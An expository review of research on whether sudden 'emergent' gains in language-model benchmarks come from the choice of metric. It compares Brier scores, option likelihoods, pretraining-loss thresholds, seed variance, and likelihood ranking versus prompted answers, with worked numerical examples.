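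With two options, the Brier score equals 2(1 − *q*)², so it ranks models in the same order as *q*. On any question where *q* fails to follow compute, the Brier score fails to follow it too. With more options, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. In the four-option example, where the correct option has probability 0.4, the Brier score is 0.48 if the remainder is split equally among the wrong options and 0.72 if it is all on one of them. This extra variation can weaken the link with compute a little further.

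The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because they concern different properties. Using a score without a threshold is enough to remove a jump. For the score to follow compute, the probabilities of the wrong options must also stay constant or at least change in a regular way. Otherwise, the score can rise and fall as compute grows, even if it changes smoothly from one model to the next.

### Right and wrong options rise together

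Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct option against that of the wrong ones and found that the two usually rise together as compute grows. This is not very surprising, because a model trained on more astronomy text will give both "Venus" and "Mars" more probability after a question about planets, whichever is right.

The shared rise helps to explain why normalising weakens the correlation with compute so much. Suppose that over a series of models the log-probability of the correct option rises by 2.0 and that of its only competitor by 1.8, each with a random scatter of about 0.2 from model to model. The correct option's rise is ten times its scatter, so its log-probability will correlate strongly with compute. The ranking depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which rises by only 0.2. If the scatter in each is independent, the difference has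 a scatter of about 0.28, which is larger than its rise.

For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to every wrong option on every question, which might help predict where a model's answer will change. They did not test this, and it is unclear whether such trends would extrapolate when the probabilities vary so widely.

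In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text to study how to choose training data. They tested which score, measured on a small model, best predicted which of two collections would give higher multiple-choice accuracy at 1 billion parameters. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct option predicted this at least as well as any other score, including accuracy itself.

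The total probability of all the options did about as well as the probability of the right option alone. Scores that penalise probability on wrong options tended to overtake both only when compute was within a factor of ten of the target. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text on the subject the model was trained on. If so, rising likelihood in small models may mostly reflect familiarity with the kind of answer that fits, with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones developing later.

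Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any change in the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that listing the options in the prompt steers a model towards those exact phrases. This raises the total probability of the listed options but does not determine which one is most probable, so accuracy may not improve.

### Less extreme guesses

Two years before Schaeffer's paper, Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's average log-probability for the correct and the incorrect options on the three multiple-choice tasks in their survey's appendix. They found that both averages rose with scale while accuracy was still close to chance. The two averages separated at about the scale where accuracy began to climb. One of the tasks has only 32 questions, so its curves may be noisy.

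The cause must be different here, because Wei and colleagues had already normalised the probabilities over the options. The options could not gain probability from other text, and on any one question with two options, one option's probability can rise only if the other's falls. Wei and colleagues attribute the joint rise to larger models giving less extreme probabilities.

Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. A small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.01 on the other, while a larger model gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Each model gets one question right. Yet the average log-probability of both the correct and the wrong option rises from −2.31 to −0.71, because a single probability of 0.01 greatly lowers an average of logarithms.

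A model can lower its loss just by spreading its probability more evenly across the options, without getting better at picking the right answer. This weakens part of the case that accuracy hid steady progress. The Brier score has the same weakness. In the two-question example it improves from 0.98 to 0.52, and a model that always split its probability evenly would score 0.50. A smooth curve under either score can therefore begin with a long stretch in which the models only become less overconfident. To distinguish this from getting better at picking the right answer, a tester also has to plot the probabilities of the wrong options, as Wei and colleagues did.

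### Averages over a whole benchmark

Most published scaling curves average over all the questions in a benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options do not average out. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so there is no reason to expect gains and losses in accuracy to cancel.

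A tester cannot work out average accuracy from average probabilities, because a model's average probability on wrong options is little help in determining whether any one of them has a higher probability than the correct option on a particular question. Average accuracy can still be steady even if individual answers are erratic. If a model gets about half of 1,000 questions right, and chance fluctuations on different questions are independent, its average accuracy will typically be off by only about 1.6 percentage points.

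Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that averages can be very regular. At Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a single recipe and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Accuracy followed a simple formula:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

Here *Q* is the average accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0, and *C* is training compute. *A* and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. One of the twelve was ARC-Challenge, where most individual questions had lost their strong correlation with compute in Schaeffer's study. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any used in the fit, the formula predicted ARC-Challenge accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points on average. Krajewski and colleagues also report that the average log-probability and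 the average Brier score both tracked accuracy closely, with an *R*² above 0.95. (*R*² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for.)

Both sets of results can be true. A model's answer to one science question may change from right to wrong and back as compute grows, while the number of right answers out of a thousand rises steadily. The warning in the 2024 paper therefore applies most strongly to single questions and small tests.

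The regularity may also depend on tight experimental control. For this result, Krajewski and colleagues fixed the data mixture and the ratio of training tokens to parameters, and excluded from the fit any model that scored within five percentage points of guessing. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that, across published data from many sources, benchmark performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

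Researchers can also try to design tests on which likelihood and accuracy agree. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes adjusting tasks and prompts to do this. For example, in a survey of people's values, the researchers listed lettered options in the prompt and scored each option's letter together with its full text. Even so, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, the log-likelihood of the correct answer predicted accuracy with an *R*² above 0.4, a low threshold, on only 15 of 24 tasks.

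### The rank of the correct token

Option ranking compares the correct answer with a few wrong ones that a test writer chose, whereas greedy decoding compares the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often the correct next token was among the model's *k* most probable tokens. At *k* = 1, this is the share of tokens that greedy decoding would get right if all the earlier text were correct.

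They tested 24 models from four families on several kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and code, and averaged each result over at least 500,000 tokens. Writing *R*ₖ for the share of correct tokens in the top *k*, and *N* for the number of parameters (leaving out those that only convert tokens into numbers), they found

−log *R*ₖ ∝ *N*^(−α)

for values of *k* from 1 to 100. The fit was about as good as for cross-entropy loss, with an *R*² of roughly 0.99. At *k* = 1, even the exponents were similar. For the Pythia models on Wikipedia text, α was 0.079 for rank and 0.087 for the loss. An exponent of that size means slow progress. If a model ranks the correct token first 40% of the time, one ten times larger would do so about 47% of the time.

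The exponent grows with *k*, reaching 0.134 at *k* = 10 and 0.196 at *k* = 100 for the same models and text. As models grow, the correct token enters the top hundred faster than it reaches first place. The law stops holding when *k* is 20,000 or 30,000, in vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Yue and colleagues suspect that nearly every correct token then falls within the top *k* regardless of model size, leaving mostly noise.

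Rank and likelihood do not always follow the same trend, even on averages this large. On code from GitHub, the loss of the GPT-2 models barely followed a power law (*R*² of 0.09), but the share of correct tokens they ranked first followed one closely (*R*² of 0.96). To explain why the two usually run in parallel, Yue and colleagues conjecture that the ranks of correct tokens follow a lognormal distribution, with a few tokens ranked very low, and that this distribution shifts with model size. Curves derived from this assumption had slopes within 0.02 of each other, which is a loose match because the slopes are mostly below 0.1.

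The result extends the compounding argument about long answers from sampling to greedy decoding. Yue and colleagues raise *R*₁, instead of the token probability, to the power of the answer's length. They get the same kind of S-shaped curve, again assuming independent errors.

Competition with wrong tokens therefore does not by itself eliminate a scaling trend, at least in an average over half a million tokens. A smooth trend is harder to get on multiple-choice tests because they have far fewer items and test writers usually pick tempting wrong options, which are the most likely to gain probability along with the right answer. Yue and colleagues did not rank listed answers, so their smooth trend in ordinary text is compatible with the erratic one on single ARC-Challenge questions.

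## Whether sudden gains remain under continuous metrics

If an all-or-nothing score creates a jump, the jump should disappear under a score that gives partial credit. Since 2024, several groups have reported gains that still begin suddenly under partial-credit scores. The groups varied different things, including the pretraining loss, the mix of training data and the random starting point of a training run, and they did not all use "sudden" in the same sense.

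### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they have learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the far larger GPT-3 on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to mathematics, because it was trained on more text, which was also better filtered. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

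The researchers trained more than 30 models on one English and Chinese corpus, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They used twelve datasets, eight of them multiple-choice and four with written answers.

On eight datasets, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. At a given loss, the three models had about the same score, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one trained for less time. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training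 tokens, stayed close to chance on these four datasets.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, the loss falls with the number of parameters, *N*, roughly as

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. The loss drops below a threshold η once *N* exceeds *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). Du and colleagues use this to account for the jumps that Wei's 2022 survey had plotted against size. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

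"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, to test whether accuracy was responsible for the pretraining-loss threshold at which performance starts to rise above chance. Both metrics showed the same threshold, although the Brier score had also been improving before the loss reached it.

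### Why a better Brier score can mean nothing

Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement in the Brier score reflects no progress on the exam. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the letters A to D the same four probabilities, *q*₁ to *q*₄. If each letter is correct equally often, its average Brier score is

½ + *q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₃² + *q*₄²

The first and last rows of this table are the researchers' own examples, and the formula gives the two in between.

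| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Brier score | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.78 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |

The model in the first row puts all its probability on A. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. As in the two-option example of less extreme guesses, a series of models could move smoothly down the table, halving the Brier score, without learning anything that helps them answer any of the questions. They would only become better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence would be closer to how often they are right.

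Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score of a random guesser and disregard improvements above it. They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer's team had removed jumps by switching to the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score on one task otherwise looks too good. On that assumption, only the largest model beat random guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curves at smaller sizes reflect only better calibration. The objection is serious, but it depends on a guess about how another team calculated its scores.

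The 0.75 rule is also too strict. A model that puts all its probability on one letter and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, even though its accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing. The average probability of the correct letter is a better test, because it is 25% for any model whose answers don't depend on the question, however confident the model is (provided the four probabilities add up to 1). It is therefore the more important of the two continuous scores in the MMLU experiment.

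A similar problem affects raw likelihood. Xia and colleagues had earlier found that the perplexity of the correct option fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the wrong options also fell, and that the two separated only near the end of training.

### How far the loss threshold goes

Small test size does not explain the flat stretch on MMLU. The test has 14,042 questions, so chance variation in accuracy near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points, and a model that had learned a little would have scored noticeably higher. GSM8K, by contrast, has 1,319 questions and requires a written answer. A model that solved one problem in 5,000 would score zero about 77% of the time.

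Du and colleagues did not apply a continuous score to GSM8K. They showed the threshold in free generation only under exact match, so their evidence that it remains when the metric changes comes entirely from multiple-choice tests. This matters because GSM8K answers follow several steps of written reasoning, and small gains at each step can compound into an apparent jump.

Another possible explanation is that the models had to learn to answer with a letter before their knowledge could affect their scores. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the start. They suggest instead that MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. They did not score MMLU by the likelihood of each answer's full text, which would have tested the effect of the letter format more directly.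 An average score can also stay flat because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues found that, at the same loss, models trained on one web corpus looked better on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on another. The order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different emergent abilities.

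In one controlled setting, the pattern seems to hold more widely. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that small models of several sizes acquired particular recall abilities at nearly the same loss, except that the smallest acquired one at a slightly higher loss.

### Facts that become worth learning

Experiments on memorising facts show a clearer case of a sudden change. For their main experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies of up to 1.28 million people and mixed them with ordinary web text. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained models on the mixture, then had each model complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" by greedy decoding, and counted exact matches.

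They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on each of several mixes. In every mix, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The share of biographies in the training data had a similar effect. These are the averages for a 70-million-parameter model over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Biographies' share of training data | Accuracy |
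|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model got almost nothing right even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model at the same share reached 39.8% accuracy with 720,000 people in the dataset, but 1.2% with 800,000.

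Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its total loss most by using its capacity where each unit helps most. It therefore learns common patterns in web text first, and a rare fact becomes worth storing only once it appears often enough or the model has capacity to spare. The invented biographies all appear equally often, so they become worth storing at about the same point.

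The same transitions appeared in validation loss, which gives no special credit for a complete answer. The exact-match scores also don't seem to hide many near misses. Below the threshold, the small model named the right major 1.12% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy also jumped on two reasoning tasks: calculating a slope and finding the largest of 30 numbers.

This is strong evidence that a sudden gain need not come from the metric. But facts in ordinary text differ in how often they appear, so their thresholds would vary, and average accuracy might well rise gradually. The gains are also predictable, because the minimum share of biographies they require follows a power law in model size. Gu and colleagues found the same relationship for facts from Wikipedia.

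### The same model, trained again

Researchers usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer in reverse, with hints marking each digit's position. The researchers varied width and depth separately.

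At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer sums well, others failing, and few in between. As models grew, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one model per size would see a single jump from 5% to 90% about 57% of the time, and scores that fall at least once as size increases about 41% of the time.

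Zhao and colleagues plotted the two most extreme curves they could find among 250 seeds on a counting task, one with a sharp jump and one that was almost straight. Using the same seed at different model sizes doesn't meaningfully connect the results, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match was responsible for the two groups by scoring the runs with two continuous metrics. One was the highest loss on any token of each correct answer, averaged over the test, and the other was the lowest probability given to any token. The two groups remained clear on the addition task but were less distinct on the counting task, where the failed runs' scores formed a broad peak.

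These scores are still demanding because a single bad token determines the result for a whole answer. Zhao and colleagues chose them because averaging over all tokens would hide errors, which are rare. A sceptic could fairly object that the scores are continuous but far from linear, and that the original artifact argument was about both properties.

Their experiment on MMLU avoids this difficulty by using ordinary negative log-likelihood. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's results split into two groups. The log-likelihoods were also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution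 (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had only one peak.

However, the lower group scored near 0% on a test where guessing earns 25%. Those models were failing to give a valid letter, so the split was mainly between runs that had relearned the answer format and runs that had not. The models had also been repaired, so it is unclear whether ordinary large training runs would divide the same way.

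In a third experiment, 80 small models per setting learned to turn English statements into questions. When 90% of the practice sentences favoured the correct grammatical rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The six-layer models still split into two groups when measured by negative log-likelihood, so the split reflected a real difference in what they had learned.

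Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the distribution itself. No run succeeded until the network had at least three layers, or a width of at least two attention heads, and at that point a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. They interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a published curve may jump at a size well above the one at which the ability first becomes possible.

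### What continuous scores leave out

Wei defends exact match and also answers critics who said that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. Wei replotted one of the survey's curves on a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A logarithmic axis also suits how developers scale models, which is by multiplying their size. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

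One objection is that researchers have tested too few model sizes. Wei replies that testing more sizes might well show a continuous rise, but that nobody could have predicted it from the flat part of the curve. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei writes that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

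Wei also points to written reasoning, which makes small models less accurate than answering directly but makes large models much more accurate. The better method really does change with size, but this does not require a sudden jump, since accuracy with reasoning could rise gradually and overtake accuracy without it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak applies the compounding argument to whole tasks in his essay on Windows on Theory. If a task has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 61% of the time. Someone who needs the whole task done would see a sudden gain, even though per-step accuracy improved smoothly.

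Barak's own research includes a case where the loss changes abruptly too. He and several co-authors trained networks to learn parities, that is, to determine whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. Error and loss both dropped suddenly, but the weights on the relevant positions had been growing gradually. Finding this smooth measure required knowing which positions mattered, which was what the network was supposed to learn.

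*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) also looks for such early signs in language models, by tracking how many independent directions a model's internal representations use. A 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on a logical deduction task through training step 10,000 and 24% at step 50,000. The internal measure had fallen and recovered about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared. But it also reached its low point within the first few hundred steps on all seven standard benchmarks. A low point that early would come before almost any late ability, so it is little help in predicting when one will appear.

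### The best replies from the artifact side

Schaeffer's team limited its explanation to "a particular task and model family, when analyzing fixed model outputs", in an abstract that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Results on memorised biographies and exam scores do not show that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic was real. The Brier-score objection weakens the LaMDA demonstration but not the larger arithmetic test, which used exact match.

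Those who consider sudden gains an artifact of the metric can also point out that the loss threshold is a bend in the curve. MMLU scores go from flat to rising there, and Du and colleagues describe the rise as gradual. The bend is still a problem for anyone extrapolating from the flat part, but it is a weaker finding than an ability that appears all at once.

Gains may also look smoother when scores are averaged over seeds. If the chance of a successful run rises smoothly with size, so does the expected score, and part of the apparent jump comes from testing too few models. The average is of limited use to a developer who can afford only one run at the largest size, because that developer also needs to know how likely the run is to succeed.

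Berti and colleagues describe a survey by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks. The survey covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on the six harder ones, and its curves were continuous but often went up and down. Pooling so many models should hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so the survey is better evidence about the whole population of models than about any one family.

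*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it. That seems right, though much of the direct evidence comes from small models, artificial tasks or multiple-choice formats.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. If it means discontinuous, no series of real models can show whether a gain is emergent, because there is always a gap between one model size and the next. Wei does not expect a single extra parameter to take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. Researchers can test whether a gain is steep, and whether it remains steep under a score without a threshold. The gain on the biographies is steep and remains so under such a score.

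If "emergent" means unpredictable in advance, the answer depends on what the forecaster knows. The biographies would not count as emergent for someone who had already fitted the power law. The order in which models acquire abilities is also fairly regular. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation between pairs of models of 0.86 when an ability counts as acquired at a score of 0.5, and 0.53 when the cutoff is half of each model's own best score. A forecaster might therefore have a good idea of which ability comes next without knowing at what size it will appear.

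"Sudden" can also describe a gain in usefulness, which can occur even when every technical score improves smoothly. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes incremental improvement in coding with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 that crosses "an invisible capability line", after which many harder problems become solvable. Exact match on a long task may reflect this kind of change better than log-likelihood does.

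Some philosophers and complexity researchers reject all three meanings. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines developers who only build models large enough to succeed. They would have no failed smaller models to compare with, but the abilities would still have arisen somehow. On this view, researchers should look for changes inside the network instead of studying the shape of a curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose work Berti and colleagues discuss, also ask for an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

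In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a roughly similar change of strategy during training. They asked small models which of two countries was larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen mentioned more often, and later they favoured whichever came first or last in the question. With enough examples of the task, they then began to choose by size. The same phases appeared in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which had no special training examples. The researchers scored only which country the model preferred, so their experiment does not show whether log-likelihood changed suddenly or smoothly when the strategy did.

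## Comparing likelihood ranking with asking the model to answer

Much of the evidence on sudden abilities comes from grading the same outputs in different ways. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) instead tested the same models on the same questions using both likelihood ranking and prompting, and plotted both scores against model size. This is the most direct test so far of whether the two methods show the same scaling trends.

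The study used 95 open-weight models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets that cover subjects such as school science, health and common sense. The questions had 5.35 options on average, so guessing would get roughly one in five right.

For the likelihood score, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote each option as a statement. For example, a question about what type of water formation clouds form became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the options. The researchers ran each statement through the tested model separately, without the question or the other options. They counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

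For the prompted score, each model received the question with lettered options and an instruction to write only the letter of the correct one. Decoding was greedy with a limit of 15 tokens, and a pattern-matching rule extracted the answer. Responses that gave more than one answer counted as wrong.

Accuracy under statement ranking rose slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results, while prompted accuracy rose steeply, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Small models often did better under statement ranking, and large models did much better when prompted. Prompting overtook statement ranking at smaller sizes in instruction-tuned models than in base models, because tuning raised prompted accuracy but hardly changed accuracy under statement ranking.

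The same pattern appeared on each dataset, but the model size at which the two methods' scores crossed varied. It was larger on SciQ, a set of science questions on which statement ranking already scored 65% to 85%, than on OpenBookQA, another science test.

The rewritten statements seem sound. Two other language models checked 900 of them and found that 99% kept the original meaning. The sample of models has more problems. Some families appear mostly at certain sizes, and the researchers could not account for the amount of training data. They also meant to exclude mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but included two versions of one, Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are unlikely to affect the results much because the sample has 95 models.

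### Scoring the options inside the question

The paper's title is about likelihood ranking in general, but a control experiment in its appendix limits the claim. Bondielli and colleagues tested 51 models with 0.135 to 67 billion parameters using ordinary option ranking, in which the prompt contains the question and the full list of options, and each option is scored as a continuation. Accuracy on this test rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did, and the slopes did not differ significantly (p = 0.58).

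A p-value of 0.58 does not prove that the slopes are equal. It means that if they were equal, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur about 58% of the time. The estimated difference is about 0.55 standard errors, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to +4.5 times the estimate. The researchers report neither the estimate nor an interval, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter.

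The two scores were also only moderately correlated across models (ρ = 0.54). The researchers' description doesn't specify whether they scored the option letters or the full text of the options. If they scored the letters, the correlation is surprisingly low. When the answer is a single letter, greedy decoding and option ranking use the same next-token distribution, so they agree whenever the most probable token is one of the listed letters. A low correlation would then mean that many models wrote something other than a listed letter. If they scored the full text, a moderate correlation is easier to explain.

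Even so, most of the divergence between statement ranking and prompting probably comes from the change of task. Statement ranking removes the question format and the list of options, and it also replaces the written answer with a likelihood. When the control uses likelihoods but keeps the task nearly the same, the large divergence disappears. The control covers only 51 of the models, so the case would be stronger if Bondielli and colleagues had compared all three slopes on the same models.

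Bondielli and colleagues suggest that larger size and instruction tuning mainly improve a model's ability to turn weak preferences into a definite choice. This fits the results, but the list of options also contains clues to the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, one of the ten datasets in the Bondielli study, compared with about 10% for guessing. Larger models may be better at using such clues, which would steepen the curves for prompting and the control but not the one for statements scored one at a time.

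In this study, the scaling trends for likelihood scoring and prompted answers look similar when the model chooses from the same list under much the same prompt, but they can diverge widely when the likelihood test uses a different task. Every prompted answer was a choice from a list, so neither experiment shows whether free generation scales like likelihood scoring.

### Several wordings for one answer

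Removing the list of options from the prompt also makes likelihood scores more vulnerable to surface form competition, in which several phrasings of one answer split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with a question about what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and so little to "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" scores higher.

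One scoring rule divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". This largely cancels out the penalty for rare phrases like "whirlpool bath". Across 16 test sets, this rule did best or tied for best more often than any other at every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

It is less clear whether it works by removing competition between wordings. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the cause-and-effect questions in COPA, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option instead of scoring the options, which left no different wordings to compete. They report that plain likelihood does better on the reversed questions, but in their table accuracy improved for only four of eight models. For the two largest, it fell from 79.2% to 79.0% and from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions also read less naturally,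 which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Wiegreffe and colleagues later found a way to bound the effect of competition. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, reassigning it cannot change which option wins. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still win by 0.55 to 0.45. When they showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets.

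A statement scored alone competes for probability with every other way of expressing the same fact, which helps to explain why the control in the 2026 study behaved so differently from statement ranking. This competition would flatten the curve only if it capped accuracy or got worse with model size, and Bondielli and colleagues did not measure it.

### How length corrections change the slope

Holtzman and colleagues also provide an early example of a correction changing a scaling trend. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested when the prompt did not list the answer options. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

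| Dataset | Score used to rank the options | 2.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Log-likelihood | 34.5% | 57.6% | 23.1 |
| HellaSwag | Log-likelihood per token | 41.4% | 77.2% | 35.8 |
| HellaSwag | Relative to a neutral phrase | 34.2% | 53.5% | 19.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Log-likelihood | 33.2% | 61.0% | 27.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Log-likelihood per token | 36.0% | 57.4% | 21.4 |
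| CommonsenseQA | Relative to a neutral phrase | 44.7% | 66.7% | 22.0 |

On HellaSwag, the gain from the same increase in model size is nearly twice as large when answers are scored by likelihood per token as when they are scored by likelihood relative to a neutral phrase. On CommonsenseQA, dividing by answer length helps the small model but hurts the large one. All these scores are likelihoods from the same models, so the choice of correction can change the scaling trend as well as individual answers.

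Statement ranking has a length problem of its own, because perplexity averages over the whole statement, including the words that all the options share. Suppose every statement starts with the same 20 tokens, with a total log-likelihood of −60. One option adds a single token at −2, and another adds four tokens totaling −9. The short option has the higher log-likelihood both in total and per answer token (−2 against −2.25). But averaged over the whole statement, the short option scores −62 ÷ 21 = −2.95 and the long one scores −69 ÷ 24 = −2.88. The long option ranks first because it adds more tokens that are, on average, easier to predict than the shared opening, which lowers its perplexity.

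The shared words also shrink the differences in perplexity between statements. Bondielli and colleagues found that the perplexities of a model's first and second choices were usually almost the same, which they interpret as a sign of weak preferences. The gap is small partly because averaging over 25 tokens dilutes a difference that lies in two or three of them. With margins that small, a slight bias towards longer options could change many answers. The researchers checked length by comparing each statement with its own question and answer, which does not rule out length differences between options.

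### First tokens and written answers

Many benchmarks use an even simpler method for tuned models, taking the option letter most likely to be the first token of the reply as the model's answer. But a tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the top-ranked letter may then differ from the one the model chooses in its full reply.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the difference by giving six tuned models the same prompts and comparing the two readings. They trained a classifier to identify which option each written reply had chosen. The results for Meta's Llama 2 chat models on MMLU cover three sizes:

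| Parameters | First token and written answer disagree | Accuracy from the written answer | Accuracy from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| 70 billion | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

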